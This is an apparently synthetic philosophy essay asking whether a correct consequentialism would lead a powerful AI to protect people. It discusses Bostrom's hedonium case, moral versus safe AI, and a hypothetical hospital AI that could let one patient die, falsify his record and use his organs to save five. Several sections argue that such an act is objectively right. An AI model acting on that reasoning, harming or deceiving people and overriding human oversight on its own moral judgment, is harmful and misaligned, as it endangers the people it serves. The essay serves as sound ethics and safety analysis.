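# Indirect and self-effacing consequentialism: would a correct moral theory tell an AI to protect people?

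## Why a correct moral theory might be bad for people

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories that judge by results. On the most familiar version, act-consequentialism, an act is right only if no available alternative has better (expected) consequences. Utilitarianism adds that the results that matter are gains and losses in well-being, summed over everyone, with equal benefits counting equally, whoever receives them. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, describes versions of consequentialism that also value equality, versions that give priority to the worse off, and versions that let agents favour those close to them. He sets the last group aside, and the discussion below likewise considers only fully impartial consequentialism.

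The definition uses expected value because agents rarely know what an act will lead to. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hooker's example is an act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of an outcome worth −3. The good outcome contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2 and the bad one 0.6 × −3 = −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the only alternative is to do nothing, at a value of 0, the act is right by a small margin. If the evidence instead supported a 35% chance of the good outcome, the total would be −0.2 and the act would be wrong. An agent whose probability estimate is off by five percentage points can therefore choose the wrong act even if the calculation is correct.

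From here on, we assume for the sake of argument that there is a correct ethics and that it is consequentialist. Many people deny one or the other, but granting both lets us ask what would happen to human beings if a very capable AI acted on that theory. The result might be bad for people even if the theory is correct and the AI follows it.

### The hedonium case

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a proposal he calls moral rightness, which is to build an AI whose goal is to do whatever is objectively morally right. The AI, which is smarter than its builders, would have to work out what that is. It might conclude, correctly, that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes Bostrom's suggestion that the AI might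 then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organised to run computations that produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains don't produce pleasure efficiently, so the AI would convert their matter too, and everyone would die.

The AI counted people's well-being at full weight, and the total still favored an outcome that is bad for them. It has no bug, no false beliefs and no ill will toward anyone. We are also assuming that it has the right values, so this differs from the usual worry about powerful AI, which is that it will have the wrong ones.

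Bostrom does not want this outcome, and he suggests a compromise in which the AI would have everything except a preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could build civilizations lasting billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium, so the loss would be around one part in a hundred billion. Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer this. He acknowledges that anyone with that preference is not putting moral permissibility ahead of everything else, but adds that they can still place great weight on morality.

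Haggstrom is not convinced by the last part. He imagines Bostrom writing the final lines of the AI's program and choosing between the two worlds. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way, where Bostrom might be choosing 10^24 thriving beings over 10^45 even happier ones. Haggstrom suggests that taking comfort in the Milky Way being a small fraction of the universe looks like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

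This seems to be a correct reading of act-consequentialism. The theory compares the available alternatives, and the size of the rest of the universe does not change the difference between them. Even if each inhabitant of the preserve is given a billion times the weight of each hedonium being, conversion still comes out ahead by a factor of a trillion on Haggstrom's illustrative numbers. Haggstrom admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the preserve, but neither claims that hedonistic utilitarianism permits this.

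It would help somewhat if hedonism were false, because there would then be no case for making hedonium as such. But the argument requires only that some good can be added up and that some other use of matter would produce more of it than people do. A broader account of well-being could leave humans just as exposed if there can be digital minds with what Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call superhumanly strong claims to resources.

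Haggstrom also considers a grimmer case, in which every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure and evolution has deluded sentient beings about this. The highest possible total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, reached only if no sentient beings existed, so an AI acting on hedonistic utilitarianism would set about exterminating them. One can doubt the premise, since most people, including Haggstrom, report being happy. But if the premise were true, the theory would offer people no other protection.

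### Moral AI and safe AI

*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024) distinguishes morally aligned AI from safe AI. An AI is morally aligned only if it has a set of rules or heuristics that largely guide its behaviour and that it can use to evaluate almost any act it might take, accurately and quickly enough to be useful. These rules or heuristics must also have a good claim to be called moral, for instance because they come from a plausible moral theory. An AI is safe if its behaviour does not unduly harm or endanger humans, and perhaps other sentient beings. D'Alessandro leaves the boundary of "unduly" open and concentrates on harms that anyone would consider undue, such as extinction.

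An AI can be safe or moral without being both. A dishonest and abusive chatbot is safe, though not at all moral, if it is confined to a sandbox with a few researchers who know not to take its insults seriously. A consequentialist AI that would sacrifice many human test subjects to maximize expected utility may be following its moral theory exactly, but it isn't safe.

Someone might object that if the second AI's acts are morally justified, the harms they cause are justified too and shouldn't be called unsafe. D'Alessandro has several answers, and the most practical is about confidence. To trust a harmful act because a morally aligned AI chose it, people would have to be confident that the moral rules they aimed for are correct, that training instilled them, that the AI applies them properly to concrete cases, and that it approximates them well where it cannot apply them directly. If each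 of these is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 66%, which is too low to justify accepting extinction.

When morality and safety conflict, D’Alessandro would put safety first, for four reasons.

1. People can usually reverse a safety measure. They cannot reverse extinction, or an AI that has seized enough power to lock in a bad future. While any doubt about the AI's principles remains, it makes sense to keep the option that leaves other options open.
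2. What is morally best may not be what one ought to do all things considered. People might have compelling non-moral reasons to prevent the end of humanity even if morality required it, such as the long-term plans that extinction would cut off.
3. There may be no true moral principles at all. In that case moral rules have perhaps the force of strong social conventions, while people's reasons of plain self-interest to protect humanity's future remain.
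4. People may have a moral reason to defend humanity even against an agent they take to be ethically exemplary.

D'Alessandro claims that safety should take priority when the risk of catastrophe is large enough, but not in every case. Suppose an AI would kill five people to perfect a technology that dramatically improves human life. It would be unsafe by many reasonable standards, but he declines to conclude that nobody should build it.

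### The benevolent aliens

The fourth reason comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagines aliens arriving on Earth in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). If they are hostile and want to destroy humanity, it is easy to justify people defending themselves. But suppose they are benevolent and reasonable, and have been much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much self-assertion by one species is destabilizing, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Others would collaborate on principle, and Williams expects the utilitarians to be among them.

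Williams then adds that these same fair-minded and farsighted aliens might conclude that human prejudices can't be reformed, and that things in this part of the universe will never get better until humans are removed. The principled collaborator may feel reluctant, but she has already agreed that loyalty to one's own species is a prejudice, so she can't be sure that her reluctance isn't more of the same. Williams says that the aliens would not necessarily reach this conclusion, and that the collaborators would not necessarily agree with it. He thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left at that point.

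D'Alessandro takes Williams to hold that it would be right to resist. Williams's essay is less explicit, though its last lines leave little doubt that he sympathizes with resistance. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends the underlying idea that loyalty to humanity is a value people already have, and that it is at least as well founded as the values its critics appeal to. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whom Grau is answering, thinks that "it's a human being" is no better a reason than race or sex, and that the badness of suffering is a different kind of reason.

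If an impartial consequentialism is correct, as we are assuming here, then Savulescu has the stronger argument, because Williams denies that assumption. But even if Williams is right, he has given only human beings a reason to resist. The AI is in the same position as the aliens, and loyalty to the human species gives it no reason to stop, because it isn't human.

D'Alessandro's other reasons have a similar limitation. The third does not apply if we assume a correct ethics. The second, like the fourth, is a reason for people to resist the AI, and an AI that acted on the moral theory alone would disregard it. Only the first could influence the AI itself. An AI unsure of its principles or calculations might find higher expected value in leaving humanity alone, because it could always reverse that choice but not the alternative. How much this protects people depends on how unsure the AI is,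 and it would be unwise to count on a very capable AI being very unsure.

### What makes an act right, and how to decide

So far, the AI has decided what to do by estimating the expected value of every available act and performing the one with the highest. Does a correct consequentialism require it to decide that way?

Consequentialists usually distinguish a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone thinks about it when acting. A decision procedure is how an agent decides what to do, for example by calculating or by following rules. Even in everyday choices, trying to apply the criterion directly may not be the best procedure. Hooker imagines choosing between two inexpensive bicycles for the ride to work. By the criterion, the better purchase is the bicycle that would serve him better. But every working day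 he spends researching the question, he walks to work and loses 45 minutes. Over three months, at twenty working days a month, he would lose 45 hours, though the bicycles hardly differ. He would do better to buy one today that looks sound, even though this procedure will sometimes pick the worse bicycle.

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used the distinction to defend the theory against critics who thought it unworkable. Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish text, goes through their objections. One objection is that someone who stops to weigh the benefits of rescuing a drowning man has thereby decided against rescuing him. Another is that calculating is itself an act, so an agent who must choose between A and B also has option C, to calculate, and then option D, to consider whether A, B or C is best, and so on forever. Act-utilitarians usually reply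 that they rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping promises and helping people in trouble. The critics respond that the agent must still decide each time whether to trust the rule or examine the case, which starts the regress again.

Bales thinks all such arguments confuse an account of what makes acts right with a method for choosing them. If pulling the man out had the best consequences, the rescuer who jumped in without thinking did the right thing. Bales argues only that these difficulties do not refute act-utilitarianism, not that it is true or easy to apply.

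If an agent would do less good by calculating consequences than by following rules, then by the consequentialist's own standard it has reason to stop calculating. Indirect consequentialism is any view that judges by consequences but holds that agents should not decide by calculating them, at least most of the time. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, associates the utilitarian form with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. The next section covers their versions and Derek Parfit's related work.

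Hooker reports that virtually all consequentialists agree that the best decision procedure is to be disposed to follow common-sense rules, including those against physical attack, theft, promise-breaking and lying. People would very much like a powerful AI to follow these rules.

### The indirect argument

Put these pieces together and there is an argument that a correct consequentialism would lead an AI to protect people after all. Call it the indirect argument. It has four premises:

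1. The correct criterion of rightness is consequentialist.
2. An AI would do more good by following rules than by calculating case by case.
3. The best rules for it to follow protect human beings.
4. The AI would adopt those rules and keep them.

An AI that followed indirect consequentialism would refuse to convert the galaxy into hedonium, even if doing so would have the best consequences. It would decide by following rules rather than by comparing consequences, and one of those rules forbids killing people. This protection comes from the correct theory, properly understood, so nobody has to rank safety above morality or favor their own species. If the argument succeeds, following the correct theory does not require sacrificing human welfare.

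This strong conclusion depends on all four premises. The following sections take premise 1 as given and test premises 2 to 4 in turn.

Premise 2 has wide support where the agents are human. Hooker argues that people lack information, that getting more takes time and resources, that they miscalculate, that they are biased in their own favour, and that nobody could trust neighbours who would steal or break a promise whenever doing so seemed to have better consequences. Most of these reasons depend on human limitations, and it is unclear how many would apply to an AI that knew far more and made far fewer mistakes. If premise 2 fails for such an AI, it goes back to calculating which act has the best consequences, and the hedonium case becomes a concern again.

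Even if an AI follows the best rules, those rules are the ones that best promote the impartial good, which gives humans no special weight. The rules that Hooker lists were justified for a world where humans are the ones acting and, mostly, the ones affected. Having moral rules to follow also isn't enough to make an AI safe. The main thesis of D'Alessandro's paper is that AI systems governed by standard versions of deontology, the tradition built on duties and prohibitions, need not be especially safe.

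Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook because it sounds like a matter of follow-through. An agent that adopts a rule because following it does more good than calculating can notice when that stops being true. A person who has kept promises for forty years will probably go on keeping them out of habit and shame, even when breaking one seems to have higher expected value. Showing that an AI has good reason to adopt a rule doesn't settle whether anything would hold the AI to it in the same way.

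## What Hare, Railton, Parfit and rule-consequentialists tell an agent to do

The philosophers behind the indirect argument agree that an agent should mostly follow rules, but they disagree about what to say when breaking a rule really would do more good.

Suppose an AI runs a hospital. Five of its patients will soon die without transplants. A sixth has an infection that the AI could easily treat, and his organs match all five. The AI concludes that it could withhold the right antibiotic, record that the treatment failed, and use his organs to save the others. Nobody would ever find out. Call this the hospital act.

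Suppose the AI is right about all of this, including the effects on the staff, the families and its own later conduct. If every life counts equally, letting the sixth patient die saves five people and loses one, for a net gain of four. Act-consequentialism then implies that letting him die is right and treating him is wrong. The distinction between killing him and letting him die does not affect this conclusion.

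In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes what is objectively right, which depends on an act's actual effects, from what is subjectively right, which depends on what the agent believes or ought to believe about those effects. A doctor who does something very likely to kill a patient deserves blame even if it happens to save the patient's life. In the hospital case, the AI's beliefs are both justified and true, so nobody can object that it miscalculated.

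Parfit points out that a consequentialist can hold that deception, coercion and betrayal are bad in themselves. This would protect the sixth patient in some cases but not all. If betraying a patient were as bad as five deaths, the hospital act would do as much harm as six deaths to prevent five. But this view gives every agent the aim of reducing the total amount of betrayal, whoever commits it, so the act would be right again if it also prevented two equally bad betrayals at other hospitals. A principle that forbids an agent to betray anyone, even to prevent more betrayals, is not consequentialist.

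The other option is to keep the criterion of rightness and change how the AI decides. Ord (2005) notes in *Consequentialism and decision procedures* that texts on consequentialism usually mention this option only briefly, though it may imply that a consequentialist should give up calculating altogether.

### Hare's two levels

R. M. Hare set out two-level utilitarianism in a 1976 essay, *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*, and developed it in his book *Moral Thinking*. At the intuitive level, people act on firm general principles such as "do not lie". At the critical level, they set those principles aside and reason as utilitarians. Hare (1981) argues that this reasoning draws on impartial sympathy. He thinks morality requires us to universalize our preferences, and that if we do this and fully understand other people's predicaments, we must have such sympathy. Critical thinking produces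 the principles for the intuitive level.

Since people usually lack the knowledge, time and impartiality that critical thinking takes, it recommends that they rely mostly on intuitive principles.

In the 1976 essay, Hare imagines a parent who can do utilitarian reasoning perfectly, whom he calls an archangel, bringing up ordinary children. The parent knows that the children would get such reasoning wrong, so he implants good general principles in them. Hare insists that these are not rules of thumb. The children will feel the greatest repugnance at breaking one and will be indignant when other people do. They will rely on these principles in everyday life, especially under stress. But their parent won't always be there, so he also teaches them to think critically as far as they can. They will need to do so on three kinds of occasion:

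1. Two principles conflict in a particular case. If the parent has chosen the principles well, this will be rare.
2. A case is so unusual that someone could reasonably doubt whether the principles fit it. This will be rarer still.
3. Someone has to choose which principles to teach. Hare thinks this is much the most important use of critical thinking, because circumstances change and the principles should change with them.

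Whether the hospital AI may move to the critical level depends largely on how its principles are worded. Its principle of saving dying patients and its principle of treating anyone in its care seem to conflict. But if this counted as a conflict, the AI could reconsider any prohibition whenever breaking it would save someone, and the prohibitions would protect very few people. A duty to save patients without sacrificing other patients doesn't conflict with a duty to treat the sixth patient, and whoever chooses the AI's principles has good reason to word them that way.

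The case isn't unusual enough either. Large hospitals must often have a patient whose organs could save several others. If the AI treated every such case as exceptional because the calculation favoured killing, it would not be using intuitive principles.

So the AI should treat the sixth patient and, insofar as an AI can, find the alternative repugnant. But according to Lebon's *Hare and moral thinking* (1984), the critical level ultimately determines what we ought to do in Hare's theory, and critical thinking with all the facts favours letting the patient die. Hare therefore seems committed to saying that the AI ought to have principles that prevent it from letting him die, even though letting him die would be right.

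If it did let him die, people brought up on Hare's principles would be indignant. Critical thinking would justify their disposition to feel that way because the disposition is useful, but this does not show that the act was wrong.

### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

Hare's agent has two ways of thinking and must know when to switch between them. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes an agent who is harder to tell apart from an ordinary decent person.

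Railton calls consequentialism "subjective" when it serves as a decision procedure and "objective" when it serves as a criterion of rightness. A sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading a life that is good by the objective standard but has no special attachment to any particular way of making decisions.

Railton gives the example of a competitive tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional tells him to devote himself to the game for its own sake. He does, and he plays better. He would have given up the new approach if it hadn't worked, but he doesn't think about this on the court, and he doesn't need to hide from himself that he still wants to win.

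Railton's moral example is Juan, who usually looks after his wife Linda because he loves her rather than because morality requires it. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs. But he would seek to lead a different sort of life if he came to think his own was morally indefensible.

This condition applies to Juan's way of life and does not require every act within it to be the best available. Railton supposes that Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip. If he had stayed at home, he could have sent the travel money to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, which would have done more good even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Juan knows this, and he could have written the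 cheque if he had tried.

Railton's objective act-consequentialist concludes that Juan acted wrongly by going. But Juan may still be right to have the character that led him to go, because if he were less devoted to Linda, he might become more cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life.

Now suppose the hospital AI is devoted to its patients the way Juan is devoted to Linda. It treats the sixth patient even though it knows his organs would save five others. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that this devotion saves fifty lives a year that a more calculating AI would lose through its mistakes, and that sacrificing a patient for his organs would do the most good only once a year. On that one occasion, four more people die because of the devotion, so it saves 46 lives a year overall. The AI should therefore keep its devotion, but by Railton's criterion it still acts wrongly when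 it treats the sixth patient.

If the AI came to believe that its devotion led to more deaths than it prevented, it would fail Railton's condition unless it tried to change. How safe the patients are therefore depends on what could convince the AI of this.

A good decision procedure need not lead to many right acts. Hooker compares two procedures that each produce 1,000 acts. With the first, 990 acts are the best available and ten are disastrous. With the second, every act is slightly worse than the best available. The second might do much more good overall. If so, most act-consequentialists would prefer it, even though their criterion implies that all 1,000 of its acts are wrong.

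Railton adds that a single exceptional act may not be right after all if it would completely undermine a valuable disposition. Perhaps an AI that let one patient die would stop being devoted to the rest. We have assumed that the AI has already counted any such effect, though a defender of the indirect argument might not readily grant this. But if the damage is large enough, the hospital act no longer does the most good, and act-consequentialism forbids it too.

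Railton also separates wrongness from blame. Calling Juan's act wrong means only that he had a better one available, not that anyone should blame him.

### Parfit on self-defeat and blameless wrongdoing

Parfit is concerned with theories whose aims people achieve less well when they try to achieve them. He calls a theory indirectly collectively self-defeating when this would be true of several people trying together. He assumes, without trying to prove, that consequentialism is self-defeating in this way.

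His reason is that the outcome would probably be worse if everyone were a pure do-gooder, someone always disposed to try to make the outcome as good as possible. Most of our happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the desire to work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. Also, if you want someone dead, you can easily persuade yourself that the world would be better without them, so it is better for people to be strongly disposed not to kill, even when they believe that killing would do good.

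None of this refutes consequentialism, because the theory applies to motives as well as acts. If being a pure do-gooder makes things worse, then by consequentialism's own standard it is wrong to become or remain one.

But the argument gives the hospital's sixth patient only limited protection. It shows that things would go badly if everyone were a pure do-gooder. Parfit allows that a few pure do-gooders might improve matters in a world where most people have ordinary motives. The hospital AI is one agent in such a world, so it needs some further reason not to be a pure do-gooder.

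Parfit also thinks that the disposition not to kill should give way when the agent believes that killing would make the outcome very much better. Killing one person to save five probably shouldn't count, or the exception would come up all the time. But an AI considering whether to fill the galaxy with hedonium would expect a gain vastly greater than four lives.

Parfit describes a case in which an agent's good motives lead her to do less than the most good. Clare could give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and she benefits her child out of love. As a consequentialist, she believes this is wrong. But she also believes it would be wrong to cause herself to stop loving her child, because that love belongs to one of the best sets of motives she could have. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing, meaning that the act is wrong but Clare isn't a bad person for doing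 it.

In the variation closest to the hospital case, Clare refrains from killing Parfit, although she correctly believes that killing him would make the outcome better. By her own theory she acts wrongly, but she is blameless because she acts on a strong disposition not to kill, which it would be wrong for her to lose. A hospital AI with the same disposition would treat the sixth patient and be blameless for the same reason.

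One objection is that no theory should demand the impossible. Clare can't both have the best motives and always do the best act, so on her theory she can't avoid acting wrongly. Parfit replies that she can always avoid deserving blame, which he thinks is enough to satisfy what is plausible in the principle that "ought" implies "can".

Another objection is that if Clare ought to have and keep a motive, acting on it can't be wrong. Parfit answers with a case about blackmail. An enemy will kill Parfit's children unless he lets himself be filmed doing something obscene. The enemy will later use the film to threaten his career, and Parfit knows he will then help with minor crimes to save it. He ought to agree to the filming to save his children. The enemy will also kill them if Parfit escapes the later threats by abandoning his career, so Parfit ought not to get rid of his disposition to give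 in. But if he refused to help with the crimes, he would lose only his career, and helping with crimes to save a career is wrong. So he ought to have and keep this disposition, even though acting on it is wrong.

This seems to be a good answer to the general claim that acts inherit the rightness of the dispositions behind them. So even a proof that the AI ought to be strongly disposed to treat the sixth patient would not show that treating him is right.

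Suppose the AI lets him die instead. It then acts rightly, though perhaps only because it lacks the disposition it ought to have. Consequentialists decide whether to blame someone by whether blame would improve the outcome. By that standard, people might have good reason to blame the AI for a right act, if this made it less likely to kill patients when its calculations were mistaken.

### Could the theory tell everyone to stop believing it?

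Clare still believes in consequentialism, and Parfit considers whether things would go better if she didn't. If people regard many of their own acts as wrong but blameless, they might stop caring much about wrongdoing. It might be better for them to believe that stealing, for example, is wrong in itself, and to feel remorse when they steal. Parfit doubts this, but he works out what would follow if it were true.

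A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should stop believing it. It is wholly self-effacing if this applies to everyone, and partly self-effacing if some people should keep believing it. Parfit imagines people using hypnosis to change their own beliefs and raising the next generation differently. They would have to forget why they had done this and hide it from future historians.

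The equivalent for the hospital AI would be to make it believe that letting a patient die for his organs is wrong in itself. The AI would then treat the sixth patient because it thought letting him die would be wrong. If act-consequentialism is true, that belief would be false even if it was useful.

Parfit thinks that consequentialism is at most partly self-effacing. If everyone forgot it, nobody would revise the replacement morality when circumstances changed, even if that morality came to increase the risk of nuclear war. He therefore thinks a few people should go on believing in consequentialism and keep evidence of how everyone else came to believe something different. If the replacement became disastrous, they could use the evidence to undermine people's belief in it.

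Bernard Williams objected that a wholly self-effacing consequentialism would no longer have any effect. Parfit disagrees. Suppose everyone believes consequentialism and therefore changes their own beliefs in the way that has the best possible results. Their new beliefs, and the good outcomes that follow, are effects of the theory they used to hold.

Parfit argues that a self-effacing theory may be true even if it seems strange, because the bad effects of believing a theory do not by themselves show that it is false. He imagines that Satan exists, knows which moral theory is best, and makes belief in it have bad effects by that theory's own standard. If the best theory is utilitarianism, Satan makes things worse for everyone when people believe it. If the best theory instead forbids deception, coercion and injustice, Satan makes its believers more deceitful, coercive and unjust. Satan could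 do this to any theory, but he can't change which theory is best.

Parfit adds that the bad effects might refute the theory if they came from people successfully doing what it requires. With consequentialism, they would instead come from dispositions and beliefs that the theory requires people to avoid if they can. He concludes that these effects, like Satan's interference, would be depressing facts about reality and no evidence against the theory.

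Railton gives a similar example, in which an all-knowing demon punishes humanity to the extent that people do not use a Kantian morality. Sophisticated consequentialists would then have reason to convert to Kantianism, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton thinks this shows that whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether people should accept it.

These examples are persuasive if a moral theory can be true whether or not anyone should believe it. Parfit acknowledges that some philosophers deny this. If morality is a social product, an acceptable theory may have to be one that everyone can accept and publicly acknowledge, and such a theory could not be self-effacing. He leaves the question open. We are assuming that the correct theory is consequentialist, so a defender of the indirect argument can use Parfit's reply. But if a theory can be true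 when nobody should believe it, the hospital act can be right when every AI should believe that it is wrong.

### Rule-consequentialism

So far, rules have affected only how the agent decides. Hooker shows how awkward this can be. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but nobody saw you. The truth will annoy her and create tension between you, and a lie would have slightly better expected consequences. You follow the decision procedure that consequentialists recommend, which includes a rule against lying, and tell the truth. Act-consequentialism then implies that you acted wrongly.

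Rule-consequentialism avoids this conflict by putting rules into the criterion of rightness as well. An act is right if it is permitted by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. If those rules forbid lying in this situation, lying is wrong even if it would do slightly more good.

Rule-consequentialists ask which rules would do the most good if people in general internalized them, which means being motivated by the rules as well as knowing them. Act-consequentialists ask instead which decision procedure would do the most good if a particular agent adopted it, so their answer may vary from one agent to another. Hooker also counts the burden of teaching and internalizing the rules, which grows as they become more numerous, complicated or demanding. The best set of rules therefore can't contain an exception for every case where one would help.

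Parfit discusses a related view, which he calls Collective Consequentialism. Most rich people give very little to the poor, so ordinary consequentialism implies that a rich person should give away almost everything. Under the collective version, each should give the amount that it would be best for all rich people to give, which might be only half or a quarter of their income. Parfit finds this view appealing, but he warns that some versions require people to ignore what others will actually do, sometimes with disastrous results.

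Hooker's reasons for rules against physical attack and dishonesty also apply to the hospital act. If people knew that hospitals accepted a rule allowing them to sacrifice patients whenever doing so would save more lives, they would have good reason to avoid hospitals. The act also requires a false medical record. The best rules would therefore very probably forbid it. If so, the act is wrong even though nobody will find out and five people would live, because the effects that matter are those of the rule's general acceptance.

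Hooker also includes a rule requiring agents to prevent disasters, which overrides the other rules when they conflict. If five deaths counted as a disaster, this rule might require the AI to let the sixth patient die. Rule-consequentialists can reply that an exception allowing hospitals to sacrifice a patient whenever several others needed organs would apply so often that patients would lose the protection the original rule was supposed to give them. That seems right, but it means the act is wrong only because the stakes are too small to count as a disaster.

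Railton rejects rule-consequentialism because it could require people to follow the best rules even when nobody else accepts them and following them would be devastating. Hooker's disaster rule weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. If the AI follows the best rules, five people die where only one would have. Railton thinks consequentialism starts from the idea that what matters above all is whether people actually achieve the things that matter most to them. It is hard to see how someone who starts there could object to the hospital act when it really does the most good.

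Hooker judges moral theories partly by how well they fit our convictions about right and wrong. Someone who is confident that the hospital act is wrong can therefore count this in favour of rule-consequentialism, but the argument will not persuade someone who is confident that only results matter.

Of the views compared below, only rule-consequentialism implies that the hospital act is wrong when it really would do the most good. Hare, Railton and Parfit can all recommend building an AI that would treat the sixth patient, but each of their views implies that the AI would act wrongly by doing so. Robert Adams has proposed "conscience utilitarianism", which says we have a duty to do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand. That view could also imply that the hospital act is wrong, but Railton rejects it because he thinks the most useful conscience will sometimes demand a wrong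 act.

The table assumes that the AI's calculation is correct and that five deaths do not count as a disaster under Hooker's rule.

| View | Is the hospital act right? | How should the AI think? | Is the AI to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-consequentialism, as a criterion only | Yes | In whatever way leads to the best outcome | Only if blaming it would do good |
| Hare: two-level utilitarianism | Yes, at the critical level | By firm principles, with critical thinking for conflicts, very unusual cases and the choice of principles | If it lets the patient die, people with good principles will be indignant, and it is useful that they are |
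| Railton: sophisticated consequentialism | Yes | From devotion to its patients, as long as it thinks that this way of life is morally defensible | This is a separate question from whether the act is right |
| Parfit: consequentialism with the best motives | Yes | From the motives that do the most good, probably including a strong disposition not to kill | Not for treating the patient, which is blameless wrongdoing |
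| Hooker: rule-consequentialism | No | By the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences | Presumably yes if it lets the patient die, since it knowingly breaks a justified rule |

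## When following a rule does more good than calculating

Premise 2 of the indirect argument is that an agent does more good by following rules than by calculating case by case. Nearly all consequentialists accept this for human beings, so humans are the easiest test case. Hooker gives four reasons for it: ignorance, the time and effort calculating takes, bias, and other people's need for assurance.

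To calculate expected value, an agent needs to know which acts are open to her, what each might lead to, how good or bad those outcomes would be, and how likely they are. If she doesn't know one of these, she has to guess or give up. Finding out takes time and attention, sometimes more than the choice is worth, as with the two bicycles. People also make mistakes with the information they have, especially when they are in a hurry.

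Bias pushes these mistakes in one direction. Someone who stands to gain from an act tends to underestimate both how badly it would hurt others and how likely it is to hurt them. Expected harm is severity multiplied by probability, so a person who halves both counts only a quarter of the expected harm.

Assurance concerns how people respond when they know that others decide by calculating, and a later section covers it.

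Hooker thinks each of these problems is enough by itself to condemn calculation for everyday use. That seems too strong for the time calculation takes. An hour is too long to spend choosing a bicycle, but it is very little if a life depends on the choice. The argument for following a rule against killing, rather than calculating, therefore has to rest mainly on ignorance and bias.

### Mill and Moore

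Nineteenth-century critics of utilitarianism complained that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect the general happiness before doing it. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, replied that people have had the whole past of the human species to learn what effects different kinds of acts tend to have. He calls the resulting rules secondary principles. Someone tempted to murder or steal doesn't have to work out on the spot whether murder and theft are bad for human happiness. Similarly, sailors carry an almanac calculated in advance instead of doing the astronomy at sea.

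A secondary principle gives the result of earlier calculations, which draw on far more experience than any one person has. Mill expected people to keep improving these principles and to appeal directly to utility when two of them conflict.

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) reached the stricter conclusion that an individual should never break a rule that is both generally useful and generally observed. He argued this even though he saw moral laws as merely statements that certain kinds of action will have good effects. He also granted that neglecting an established rule will sometimes be the best course, since no kind of action has the best effects in every case.

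He reasoned that if keeping the rule does good in the large majority of cases, then breaking it is probably wrong in any particular case. The individual's only reason to think otherwise is her own judgment that her case is different, and she knows too little about the effects of particular acts for that judgment to carry much weight. She is also likely to be biased, because she usually considers breaking the rule when doing so would get her something she wants. Exceptions exist, but she can never know that she is facing one.

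Moore's conclusion applies only to rules people already follow, since one person usually can't get everyone else to adopt a better one. He also held that we can show an action to be generally better only under certain circumstances, so a large enough change in them could cast doubt on even a familiar rule.

The step from "probably wrong" to "never" needs more support. If 99 out of 100 acts of some kind do harm, an agent needs strong evidence that hers is the exception, but it doesn't follow that her evidence can never be strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how often she makes mistakes and how much harm they do.

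### A model of false alarms

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations in which it could break a rule against killing. In ten of them, killing one person really would save five, for a net gain of four lives. In the other 990, killing one person would save no one. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

Compared with always following the rule, an agent that always broke it would gain 40 lives in the ten cases where breaking it helps and lose 990 in the others, a net loss of 950. An agent that never made a mistake would break the rule only in those ten cases and gain 40 lives.

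Now suppose the agent spots 90% of the good cases. It breaks the rule in nine of them and gains 9 × 4 = 36 lives. But it also has a false-alarm rate, the share of harmful cases in which it concludes that breaking the rule would do good. If that rate is 10%, it kills 99 people for nothing, and its total is 36 − 99 = −63 lives.

This agent judges 900 of the 1,000 cases correctly but still does worse than an agent that follows the rule without thinking. Harmful cases are so much more common than good ones that the harm from a modest error rate among them outweighs everything the agent gains.

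With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same agent would needlessly kill 9.9 people on average. Its total would be 36 − 9.9, or about +26, so it would do more good by calculating than by following the rule. The two policies do equally well when false alarms kill 36 people on average, which happens at a rate of 36/990, or about 3.6%.

In general, let *p* be the share of cases in which breaking the rule does good, *g* the gain in each of them, and *h* the share of them that the agent spots. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate and *c* the cost of each mistake. Compared with always following the rule, acting on its calculations gains the agent, on average per case:

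*p* × *h* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*

Calculating does better only if this is positive, that is, if *f* is below (*p* × *h* × *g*) / ((1 − *p*) × *c*).

The table keeps the gain at four lives and the share of good cases spotted at 90%, and varies the rest.

| How often breaking the rule does good | Cost of each mistake | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 10 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 case in 100 | 1 | 3.6% |
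| 1 case in 1,000 | 1 | 0.36% |
| 1 case in 100 | 1,000 | 0.004% |

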